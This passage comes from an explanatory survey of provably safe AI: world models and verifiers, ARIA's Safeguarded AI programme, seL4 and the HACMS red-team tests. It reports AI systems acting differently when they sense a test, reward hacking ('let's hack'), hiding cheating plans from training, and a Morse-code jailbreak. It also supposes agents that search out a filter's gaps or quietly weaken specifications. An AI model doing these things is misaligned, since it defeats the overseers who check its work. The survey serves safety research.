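or about 1%, which is ten thousand times the figure in the proof. If mathematicians make the proof a thousand times stronger and reduce ε to one in a billion, the overall bound is still about 1%. If somebody reads the plate on the pump and halves the doubt, the bound falls by half.

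The real risk may be lower, but only evidence can show this or reduce δ. If the model held in 299 independent installations, the engineer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of installations. To lower that limit to one in a million, she would need about three million installations. Testing the world model therefore relies on the same statistical testing that Dalrymple and colleagues find inadequate for AI systems.

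Testing a world model is easier in some respects. Every sensor reading tests it, even when nothing dangerous happens, and many systems can share one model. However, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI will have to generate models of very complex environments, such as the economy or an ecosystem. An AI that wanted its own plans to pass could write a model that is accurate except on the points that decide whether those plans pass. This is a reason for them to insist on models that people can read and audit.

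### Sets, margins and fallbacks

Dalrymple and colleagues' main remedy is over-approximation. The tank's model set only an upper limit on the flow, and they suggest modeling people similarly. The model would specify a range of actions a person might take, without assigning them probabilities, and the proof would have to cover them all.

This can become very restrictive. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, even if it reacts instantly. Someone at the kerb can step into its path in half a second, during which the car covers about 7 metres. If she starts when the car is 10 metres away, it can neither stop in time nor get past before she is in its path. A model in which any pedestrian might do this at any moment therefore rules out driving past people at 50 km/h, unless the car can always swerve. Engineers who want a useful car have to assume that pedestrians rarely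 do it, and the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true. The problem is worse for conversation. Nora Ammann, one of the framework's 17 authors, defends the framework in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A commenter there asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and nobody seems to have an answer yet.

Another remedy is to keep checking the model while the system runs. If observations stop fitting the model, a backup system takes over and brings everything to a safe state. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching the system off is often not enough, because a moving car without a controller is not safe. For cars, they propose a backup with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about the road. If such checks caught 99% of model failures in time and the backup always worked, they would reduce a 1% risk from model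 failure to 0.01%. But somebody would have to justify the 99% estimate too, and checks can only detect failures that show up in the data before the harm is done.

Operators could also limit the period the guarantee must cover. The AI would run for, say, an hour and then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it for another hour. Predicting one hour is much easier than predicting a decade. But if the specification covers only harm within the hour, the verifier will allow the AI to release a chemical that poisons a river over several years.

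Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. If an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, they argue, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But an AI needs to find only one way to cause harm, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. The AI can also change its plan along the way, whereas the proof is fixed in advance. They also reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This allows a regulator to challenge a particular assumption, but it doesn't make δ any smaller.

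### The case against relying on tests and supervision

Dalrymple and colleagues think this effort is necessary because existing methods are not good enough, at least for very capable systems. Such a system may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. In *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) report that current AI systems already behave differently depending on whether they infer that they are in a simulation. They also mention a system that consistently explained how to build bombs when people asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release.

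Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers can get more out of tests by combining components. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But if fog makes both detectors fail, the errors are not independent and the calculation is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer to draw on theory, as bridge builders eventually did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. AI may be a harder case because an AI system, unlike a bridge, could search for gaps in the theory.

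Dalrymple and colleagues are more favourable to interpretability. If researchers could extract a readable policy from a network, they might prove its safety directly, without a separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this would be easier, because a good policy can be far more complicated than the world it acts in. For example, a strategy for playing chess well is longer than the rules of the game. This comparison supports their view less outside games, where nobody has a full list of the rules.

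Human supervisors can be fooled or pressured. A system that learns from human approval might learn to seize control of whatever records that approval. Ammann argues that some AI systems may no longer be safe for people to talk to directly, because they could exploit human psychology. She thinks their outputs should pass through the verifier first. Song and colleagues expect that even with honest systems, people's speed of thought, attention to detail and reliability will naturally limit what they can control.

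People who work with these methods have the strong reply that they can use them on AI that already exists. In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the guaranteed approach "vaporware". He complains that its advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but call for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing that it matters. He also calls it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Another commenter finds "vaporware" unfair because the framework was less than a year old and its researchers had not promised any major demonstration by then.

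Hatfield-Dodds also considers run-time monitoring an excellent idea but argues that it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This is an objection to the word "guaranteed" more than to the method. The guarantee depends on the world model being accurate, so it makes sense to monitor whether it is, just as the tank needs a flow meter despite its proof.

Song and colleagues argue for continuing with the other methods as well. Research into the internal workings of neural networks might reveal representations of deception, or show whether an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge has worked. Weaker, trusted AI systems could monitor stronger, untrusted ones. None of these methods yet provides a guarantee, and Song and colleagues acknowledge setbacks. For example, when one developer trained a model not to write down plans to cheat, it learned to hide the plans and kept making them.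 Dalrymple and colleagues want a portfolio of methods that includes tests, so much of the dispute is over how dangerous a system must be before tests are no longer enough, and whether proofs will be available by then.

### Deciding what counts as harm

The construction requires someone to have written φ. For anything like a general assistant, writing φ is probably the hardest task left to people, and more computing power alone won't complete it.

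Someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Other industries sometimes use a curve that limits how often accidents of each size may happen. A regulator might tolerate an accident that kills ten people once a century, but one that kills a thousand only once in a million years. Deaths are easy to count, but people disagree about whether an insult or a persuasive advertisement does harm at all. Song and colleagues call disagreement about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable" and suggest using procedures, such as voting, that people accept even when they lose.

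Dalrymple and colleagues hope that formal specifications will make democratic oversight easier, because outsiders can read them and object. They compare this with other safety-critical industries, where developers must state the assumptions behind their safety assessments, and regulators and the public can challenge them. However, few voters can read probabilistic logic, so most would have to rely on experts to explain the specifications they had agreed to.

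Harm also requires a comparison. Suppose a medical AI recommends a drug that causes nausea but prevents a stroke. The drug helps the patient compared with no treatment, but harms her compared with a better drug that the AI could have recommended. Philosophers and computer scientists, including the framework's co-author Joseph Halpern, have proposed formal definitions of harm that use such comparisons. Using these definitions still requires choosing what to compare with, and the world model must predict what would have happened otherwise as well as what will happen.

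A specification can easily omit side effects. The framework requires the world model to cover only the effects that matter to the specification. If the specification for a household robot mentions injuries to people but not to pets, the model need not include pets, and the proof will succeed whatever happens to them. The people writing the specification can add pets and any other omissions they notice, but they will never know that the list is complete. Specifications for verified software are much simpler, and even they have contained mistakes.

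A broader rule, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world, avoids the list. Dalrymple and colleagues call such rules conservative, because a system that obeys them would be safe, but they also rule out many safe systems. For example, a household robot could be safe and still break the rule, because it has to influence a room to tidy it. Such rules therefore suit an AI that only answers questions better than one that has to act in the world.

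Then there is the risk that a capable system games the definition. Suppose a filter recognises 99% of harmful plans, and a system generates plans until one passes. If it tries 500 harmful plans and the filter's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

A filter that looks reliable on random plans is nearly useless against a system that searches for the filter's mistakes, even with a valid proof that the system never carries out a plan the filter rejects. Song and colleagues report a case in which an AI found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. People can also split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, so a specification that judges each answer separately may approve every step towards a weapon.

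Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial remedy by allowing only specifications that a system can, at least in principle, satisfy completely. An AI told to raise profits has a reason to keep looking for tricks, however high profits already are. If it only has to keep the probability of an accident below a limit, it gains nothing more once it meets that limit. This gives the AI less reason to exploit flaws in the specification, but it doesn't correct them.

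Learning the specification from people's behaviour is difficult because the same behaviour usually fits several sets of preferences, even with unlimited data. Someone who takes the stairs every day may enjoy the exercise or be afraid of lifts, and a robot that repairs the lift to help her is guessing at her reason. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the AI treats the person's preferences as unknown and has to learn them, for example from her feedback. The person still has to understand her own preferences, which change and sometimes contradict each other.

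AI may be most useful here for finding situations in which two candidate specifications give different verdicts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could search for these situations, and people would then decide which verdict is right. For example, suppose a robot sees its owner about to eat spoiled fish. One specification forbids taking things out of people's hands, and the other forbids standing by while they poison themselves. Most people could settle this case without knowing any logic. The method works as long as the AI shows people the cases that matter, but they have no independent way to check that it does.

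### Reception and learned world models

Song and colleagues include "guaranteed safety by design" among their research priorities and cite the 2024 paper for it. They say that, with current models and methods, such techniques cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. They see a nearer-term use in guaranteeing only some modules of a system, which would leave people less to control themselves. The endorsement is not quite independent, because Bengio, Russell and Tegmark were three of the eight members of the drafting committee and Dalrymple was a contributor. Still, participants from several leading AI companies also contributed, and the document is presented as a synthesis of points of broad agreement. Dalrymple's employer, the British research agency ARIA, funded a programme to build the framework.

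Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes agents that learn to act while building a world model suitable for proofs, which a verifier can analyse. In his example, a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse has trained mostly in the main corridor. It discovers a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, although the robot has hardly any data from there and has never seen the forklifts that use the route. In Delgrange's design, the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified because the model's estimate of its own reliability there would be too low.

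This addresses δ directly by restricting the guarantee to places where there is some reason to trust the model. The design builds on an existing technique in which the agent keeps every model that is consistent with its data and adopts a new policy only if the policy is provably an improvement under all of them. With little data, many models remain, so the agent can change very little, but it can change more as data accumulates. Delgrange writes that these methods so far need a great deal of data and don't scale to general environments.

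For places the robot has never seen, Delgrange proposes having a language model write the world model as a program. A verifier checks the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples, the language model revises the program, and the robot tries it out and collects new data. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and reports no experiments with the complete system. He warns that the programs may be inconsistent, that verification may be too slow for repeated revisions, and that errors may grow as the model or the specification drifts.

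When a blocked corridor makes the original task impossible, Delgrange has the language model rewrite the specification as well as the world model. The change to the specification deserves more attention than he gives it. It may be harmless in a warehouse, but Tegmark and Omohundro reserve the specification for people, and Dalrymple and colleagues want society to deliberate on it. If no person approves the new version, the verifier may certify that the robot meets a requirement written by the language model.

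It is also unclear how to measure whether a learned model is good enough. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone. A model could predict 99.9% of the robot's movements correctly and be wrong only about the forklifts. Errors can also enter through, for example, the sensors or the model's memory of earlier events, and persist when the model updates itself. Yu therefore calls for measurements that connect the model's behaviour to the safety of the whole system in operation.

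## The British Safeguarded AI programme

The Guaranteed Safe AI framework describes what a safety guarantee should contain. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, set aside £59 million to find out whether anyone could build one. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the plan three months before the framework paper, which has the same first author. Work began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. ARIA has since changed much of the plan. It cancelled the machine-learning part and now wants to work on proofs about computer security before returning to power grids.

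### From a discussion of risks to a running controller

Dalrymple calls the safeguard a gatekeeper, meaning an AI that works out what another AI's actions would lead to and keeps it within agreed limits. In practice it is a workflow that involves several AI systems and many people. For an electricity grid, where supply has to match demand at every moment, the steps would be:

1. People whom the grid affects discuss which risks they would accept. A language model helps turn their conclusions into a numerical specification.
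2. Engineers write a world model of the grid. Other AI models help by questioning experts, extracting equations from scientific papers and reading data out of spreadsheets and technical drawings. People review every change, as programmers do with code.
3. An AI trains a neural network to run the grid. When the verifier finds conditions under which the network breaks the specification, the next round of training includes them.
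4. Another AI searches for a proof that the network keeps the probability of harm below the limit from every starting condition the world model allows. A proof checker goes through the resulting certificate.
5. Representatives of the affected groups look at the guarantee and decide whether to deploy the network.
6. While the grid runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model, and a backup controller can take over.

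Dalrymple would limit the AI in the first two steps to roughly human ability but allow far more capable AI for training and proof search. This makes sense because the proof checker can't detect a misleading world model.

One of his examples of a specification is

P(someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

The comparison avoids blaming the AI for accidents that would have happened anyway. But the result depends heavily on what counts as the AI doing "nothing". A grid without a controller would soon black out. If the world model counts everyone in that blackout as harmed, a controller that causes the same blackout harms nobody who would otherwise have been safe, so it meets the specification. If someone notices this gap, they can close it by adding a separate requirement to keep the power on.

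With a backup controller, the main controller can be any neural network, even one that nobody can prove anything about. For the water tank, whose inlet delivers at most 8 litres a minute, the backup would shut the inlet. Before each action, a fast verifier checks that the backup could still prevent an overflow after it. At 92 litres, the network may open the inlet for a minute, because the level will reach 100 at most and the backup can hold it there. At 93 litres, the level might reach 101, so the verifier blocks the action and the backup takes over. The backup also takes over if the verifier doesn't finish in time.

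The proof is again by induction. Every approved action leaves the tank in a state from which the backup is safe, so the backup can safely take over whenever the verifier doesn't approve the next action. Dalrymple mentions this design, known as the black-box simplex architecture, as one of several options. It works well for a tank, which one valve can make safe. It is harder to apply to a power grid, which has no single control that makes it safe and whose backup might have to choose which districts to disconnect.

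The monitor is meant to catch errors in the world model, such as the 12-litre pump. If the tank contains 40 litres and nobody is drawing water, the gauge reads 52 after a minute with the inlet open, above the model's maximum of 48. The monitor can then raise the alarm while the tank is still half empty. But if people are drawing 5 litres a minute, the gauge reads 47, which is within the model's limit. To catch the fault, the monitor would also have to measure the outflow.

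### The demonstrations ARIA wanted

Dalrymple required that AI with a quantitative guarantee outperform existing methods and be more robust in at least one narrow field, and that full deployment be worth billions of pounds. He wanted fields that are hard because they have many parts, but where scientists already understand the parts and can measure them. The future also shouldn't be too sensitive to the starting conditions. These criteria exclude most of the cases that critics of safety proofs raise, such as the effects of a new virus or of a chatbot's advice. Candidates included power grids, mobile phone networks, supply chains, clinical trials and the weather, though the weather meets the criterion about starting conditions only for forecasts of several days or so.

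These fields affect each other. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity, for example, and a new vaccine changes the course of an epidemic. Dalrymple therefore wanted a common language in which experts could write separate world models and then combine them. The language had to handle uncertainty that people can express as a single probability and uncertainty that they can't, such as the surge in the tank's pump, where the engineer knew only the maximum probability.

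Much of the early work was on this language. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for the tooling area lists 22 theory projects, with 15 marked as active and seven as closed by August 2026. Together they are supposed to produce a single definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. Others are closer to applications, such as Alessandro Abate's project at Oxford on certifying AI agents and Mirco Giacobbe's at Birmingham on a type of certificate for systems that involve chance.

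The application teams began with interviews and hand-written models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the main programme page, describes one of these teams in detail. SAILS, led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH, works on pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and picked out the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners on AI tools that should cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

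This is useful preparation, but it doesn't yet test the gatekeeper. A test would require putting a controller with a proof in charge of real deliveries and comparing its results with those of human planners. ARIA reports no such comparison for SAILS or for energy grids, which were among its first examples.

### A cancelled grant and a new target

The machine-learning area was supposed to produce the AI models for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple wanted this work done in secret, because a method for making AI obey any specification would also work for people with harmful specifications. ARIA planned to fund up to five teams to write detailed proposals, then award a single £18 million grant to a non-profit organisation. Applications were due by 1 October 2025.

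ARIA never awarded the grant. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple says he told two colleagues that the competition would probably end without a winner. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked whether they could just stop it, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple's reason was that each of the latest four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed would soon arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling, the software that people and AI use to write and check models, specifications and proofs.

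In 2026, ARIA also dropped the second round of applications to physical systems but let the first-round projects finish. The main demonstration would now be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had defended the framework against its critics, took over as director. Agustín Martínez Suñe, who had answered Dickson's article, is now its science and technology lead.

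The new director published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann attributes the changes to AI advancing faster than expected and to an international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely to come in time. According to ARIA's programme page, the physical applications were meant to show a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. They rested on the hypothesis that companies might not release high-risk models openly, and ARIA considers that hypothesis falsified.

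### The technical idea and the political one

Faster progress in AI mostly affects who should do the work. If general-purpose models learn to find proofs without special training, the gatekeeper becomes cheaper to build, and a public agency has less reason to pay for specialised models. Such progress supports the proof-search part of the original plan.

It is less informative about the neural controllers. Dalrymple had promised to show, at least in simulation, that a learned controller for a complex system could have a proven limit on its risk and still outperform controllers without one. This was his answer to the objection that provable systems can't compete. A model that is good at writing proofs doesn't necessarily produce a network that is easy to prove things about. Cancelling the grant removed the part of the programme that was supposed to settle whether such a controller is possible,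 though researchers on some of the theory projects are still working on the question.

The lost prospect of an agreement does more damage to the original plan. Dalrymple's most ambitious hope was that the leading AI powers would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until those systems could protect humanity against rogue AI. He modelled this as a game and looked for a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing course alone. In his model, each player would be tempted to break the agreement if the wait was too long or guaranteed AI earned too little in the meantime, so he aimed for a wait of less than 15 years and earnings of more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

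This part of the plan always depended on timing. A gatekeeper for the national grid can keep the grid's own AI from causing a blackout even if nobody else uses one, but it does nothing about a dangerous model that anyone can use through a chat window. So the workflow could succeed technically and still not achieve Dalrymple's main aim for it. Ammann's replacement goal is "societal resilience", which means making important systems harder to damage when dangerous AI is widely available.

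Neither reason shows that proofs about the physical world are infeasible, but the change of course postpones the test that would help most to settle the question. Dickson's objection concerned physics and biology, and he accepts that proofs about software can be useful. Success in cybersecurity would be valuable, but it would not show whether anyone can write an adequate world model of a grid or a hospital. Ammann still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and she is considering another call for applications in 2027. The programme ends that December, which would leave little time for new projects.

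### Defenders, attackers and eight-week rounds

The case for starting with security is strong. AI is making it much cheaper to find flaws in software. Ammann (2026) argues in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter to researchers, that this helps attackers and defenders about equally, except that defenders also have to install the repairs. A water company can't restart its control system to install a repair whenever someone finds a bug, and until it does, attackers have a way in. A proof that a whole class of bugs is absent would spare the company those repairs. Earlier projects, including the American military's HACMS programme, showed that this can work for small systems, but at great expense.

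ARIA offered £20 million in a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), with a first deadline of 1 July. The agency planned to fund three to six "blue teams", each with £2.5–3.5 million, to build security software and prove its most important properties with the help of AI. A separate "red team" with £2–3 million would try to break the results. In each eight-week round, the blue teams build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the blue teams spend the last week studying the attacks and choosing their next target.

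ARIA intends the attacks to test the specification, the assumptions about attackers and the rest of the trusted base, which the proofs depend on but do not verify. If the red team breaks into a component with a valid proof, at least one of these is wrong, and the blue team learns which. This can reveal faults in a world model before they cause an accident.

A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a hostile state could spend far more time and money on a single power company than the red team can spend on each attack. There is time for about eight rounds between September 2026 and November 2027. With six blue teams, that means about 48 attacks, each with a week and roughly £42,000–£63,000 of the red team's budget. However, the red team can watch the blue teams at work, which is a considerable advantage.

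The proofs also cover only part of the threat. ARIA limits its claims to "pure cyber" attacks, which work by sending data to a machine. This excludes tricking an employee, exploiting a badly configured system, tampering with a supplier's product, and physical side channels such as measuring a chip's power consumption. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, so more than half of the damage would remain even if everyone installed proven components and nobody ever broke one.

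ARIA now reports that it is funding eight projects in this area, more than it had planned in the call. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call set a start date of 1 September, so on that schedule the red team would make its first attacks in mid-October 2026. ARIA has also kept the competition open for more blue teams. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, the next deadline is 31 October, and applicants will hear back by the end of November.

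### What people do while AI writes the proofs

A blue team typically has two to four people. ARIA expects it to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average round, or up to £1.6 million over eight rounds, which is about half of its grant. The budget reflects the division of labour in Ammann's thesis, where many AI agents produce the proofs and a small group of people tells them what to prove.

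The agents need different software from what human mathematicians use. In Ammann's design, each agent works on its own copy of a large shared database of programs, specifications and proofs, so that thousands can try different approaches at once. The database accepts a theorem only if its proof passes the checker. When two agents make incompatible changes, the database identifies the requirement that combining them would break. It also keeps failed attempts, so that people can later trace how a result came about.

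People are still needed for what the checker can't judge. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit both carefully. She wants software that helps them write specifications, work out what they want, look for mistakes and revise the result. ARIA hopes AI can then work in areas that now require human approval at every step, so the programme would replace much of that approval with work on specifications.

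Dalrymple's first idea for a showcase, a formally verified firewall, illustrates what the work involves. A firewall decides which messages may enter a network. Suppose a water company wants a proof that no message without valid credentials ever reaches its pumps. A firewall that blocks everything would meet this requirement, like the controller that never opens the inlet. Someone has to ask the operators what they need, and learn that an engineer sometimes has to stop a pump from home at night. Ammann calls this elicitation. During the audit, the software might present an unclear case, such as a message with the credentials of an employee who left last week. People decide whether it should get through, and the agents prove that the firewall meets the revised requirement.

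Agents can propose changes to specifications and assumptions faster than people can review them. If the agents propose 500 changes in a week and the team can properly examine only 50, something has to choose the 50. Ammann wants the software to direct people's attention where it matters most, which is probably unavoidable. But that choice then becomes part of the trusted base, because a mistake in the other 450 may reach the final product without anyone having read it.

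The team also shouldn't decide alone on systems that affect the public. The 2024 plan had a "sociotechnical gate", at which groups of stakeholders would agree on acceptable risks and decide whether to deploy each system. The 2026 thesis keeps this deliberation and calls for research on how to combine conflicting preferences, including when people's attitudes to risk are only partly known. Both documents mention bargaining solutions, which are mathematical rules for choosing a compromise.

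One standard rule, from the mathematician John Nash, selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose residents and factories have to agree on how much blackout risk a grid controller may take in order to save money:

| Limit on risk | Residents' gain | Factories' gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
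| Medium | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Loose | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

Adding the gains would favour the loose limit, which gives the residents almost nothing. Nash's rule selects the medium limit. It also removes the need to compare the two groups' units, since doubling all the factories' figures would double the product of the two groups' gains under every limit and leave the ranking unchanged. But the result depends on who takes part in the talks and what each group would get if they failed. Ammann does not commit ARIA to any particular rule.

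People outside the project must also be able to rely on the result. A regulator who receives a proof from a company needs some assurance that it applies to the system the company actually runs. Dickson had the same worry about the DNA synthesiser. However, the company may not want to reveal its code. Ammann hopes zero-knowledge proofs can help. These are cryptographic methods of convincing someone that a statement is true, such as that a program has a valid safety certificate, without revealing anything else. She says adapting them to systems of this size and kind needs more research.

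It is still uncertain how far the AI agents need to be trusted. ARIA's call for proposals relies on the idea behind proof-carrying code, that AI can speed up work without being trusted. In her thesis, Ammann is more cautious. The approach assumes that agents can help greatly without being trusted blindly, but she concedes that how much they help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

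Besides writing proofs, the agents help draft the specifications, suggest the assumptions and find the cases that people look at. An agent could deliberately weaken a firewall without tampering with its proofs, by describing a dangerous assumption as routine. An unreliable agent could do the same by accident. People could protect themselves by checking all of this work without AI, but they would lose most of the speed gained by using the agents. The 2024 plan reduced the problem by limiting these assistants to roughly human ability, but the 2026 thesis sets no such limit.

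Tegmark and Omohundro designed their scheme for AI that may be hostile. ARIA's programme would gain much less from such AI, and Ammann lists as an open question whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

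## Proven software, from the seL4 kernel to proofs written by AI

ARIA's move into computer security is based on the assumptions that proven software withstands attacks and that AI will make proofs cheap enough for wide use. The evidence that proven software works goes back to 2009, long before AI could help write such software. AI-written proofs are newer, and researchers have mostly tried them on small programs.

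### A kernel that follows its specification

The best-known proven program is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel reduced to the parts that must run with full control of the hardware. seL4 manages memory, passes messages between programs and controls what each program may access.

In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported a proof that the kernel's C code always behaves as a formal specification prescribes, a property called functional correctness. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines what happens when a program makes a request, but not how the kernel does it. A more detailed version, which they generated from a prototype, fixes the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code, which is what runs. Using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, they proved that the C code can do only what the detailed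 version allows, and that the detailed version can do only what the abstract specification allows.

Much of the work on seL4 resembles the induction proof for the water tank. Around 80% of the properties the seL4 team proved concern invariants, statements that remain true whatever the kernel does. For example, a kernel may keep waiting programs in a list where each entry points to the next one and the previous one. The invariant is that stepping forward and then back always returns to the starting entry. The proof has to show that no part of the kernel breaks this invariant, including code unrelated to the list, because any code that writes to memory could damage the list by accident.

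The whole seL4 project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which controls the processor directly. Trustworthy Systems counts 7,500 verified lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) lists two person-years for designing and writing the kernel, 11 for proving it correct and nine for the tools, so the proof took more than five times as much work as the kernel itself. By 2017, the proof had grown to about 480,000 lines.

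The proven kernel is not much slower than a similar kernel without a proof, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a standard message compared with 206.

In 2009, the trusted base included the compiler (the program that translates C into machine code), the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, the code that manages the processor's caches, and the hardware. The team later proved that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler any more. Most of the other assumptions remain. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* adds that if a device writes to memory without going through the processor, someone has to verify its driver too, or the proof doesn't carry over to the system. The proof that programs can't read each other's secrets also makes an assumption about side channels, such as the time an operation takes. The seL4 project advises people who doubt the proof to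 worry about the assumptions instead, since these are much more likely to cause problems.

The guarantee also covers only the kernel. seL4 can prevent a faulty program from damaging other programs, but it can't stop that program from giving wrong answers.

### Attacking a drone and a helicopter

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested whether such proofs help against skilled attackers. In its HACMS programme, researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles with formal methods, and a "Red Team" of professional hackers tried to break in. The aircraft among them were a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly by itself or with up to two pilots.

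The Red Team had the source code and all the design documents but could not touch the vehicles. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct. Before the researchers changed anything, the Red Team spent six weeks on the vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take control of the quadcopter.

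The researchers then replaced the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they call high-assurance code. They proved that faulty or hostile input cannot make the software misuse its memory, and that the quadcopter ignores every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. They also proved that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives, which rules out the trivial solution of ignoring them all. The Red Team again had six weeks, but this time it found no way in.

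This does not show how much the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter had no security, so checking credentials would have made it much harder to hijack even without a proof. The next phase gives better evidence. Both aircraft now had a computer on which seL4 kept two compartments separate. One contained the verified code, including everything that communicated with the ground. The other ran a camera program on Linux, an ordinary operating system that nobody had verified. The Red Team received administrator rights inside the Linux compartment and could run anything there.

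Fisher and colleagues report that after six weeks the attackers had neither left the compartment nor disrupted either aircraft. They had also failed to break in from outside. In one test, they attacked from on board the drone while it was flying. The attack destroyed the camera program, but the drone flew on normally. During the helicopter's flight test, the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

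In the final phase, the researchers gave the helicopter a verified monitor that overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. In a demonstration, hostile software loaded by a mechanic or already on a camera could not make the helicopter leave the area.

Failed attacks are only limited evidence of security. Jamming the radio would have worked, because the quadcopter's guarantee covers only messages that arrive. Still, the same team with the same access had broken into every vehicle at the start.

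The compartments also mean engineers don't have to verify everything. An AI model could replace the camera program, because seL4's proof holds no matter what an ordinary program in a compartment does. But the separation only limits what the model can do to the rest of the computer.

### Bugs in verified systems

CompCert is a compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the C program it came from. Both CompCert and seL4 are good enough for practical use, but CompCert took three person-years, far less than seL4. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A compiler works in separate stages, so its proof can be divided in the same way. It is also easy to state what a correct compiler does, while nobody can briefly describe how a correct microkernel behaves.

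In 2011, a research group reported that it had found 325 bugs in various C compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. A few were in CompCert, in a part that its proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. The proven part showed none of the faults that the group found in every other compiler it tested, even after about six years of processor time.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such faults systematically. Distributed systems consist of several computers that keep copies of the same data and have to stay in agreement even when messages get lost or computers crash. The researchers examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reading the code and testing it. They found 16 bugs:

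| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment made the tool accept incorrect programs |
| Interface to unverified code | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in several pieces |

One of the Chapar bugs resembles the wrong pump on the water tank. The proven algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the unproven code that connected it to the network used a method of sending messages that may lose or repeat them. Suppose Alice stores a blank note and then replaces it with a question. Bob reads the question and stores an answer. The network then delivers a second copy of Alice's first message, and a server applies it, turning the question back into a blank. Carol can now read Bob's answer but not the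 question, which violates the system's guarantee that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause.

In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Even mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs worked as intended. All 16 bugs the researchers found were in the parts that connect the proven code to everything else. These parts typically have only a few hundred lines, so people can concentrate their checks there, and testing tools that the researchers built detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Three research prototypes are too few to estimate how often other verified systems fail.

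### How AI writes the code and the proof

Human reviewers can manage a few hundred lines, but most software projects cannot afford 200,000 lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. If AI can write the proofs, that shortage matters much less.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested how well language models do this. "Vericoding" is their word for generating verified code from a formal specification. One of their tasks is to add two numbers written as lists of zeros and ones, with the lowest digit first. The specification requires the result to be another such list whose value is the sum of the two inputs. The model receives it in a file with gaps for the program and the proof. The procedure is:

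1. The model proposes a program and a proof.
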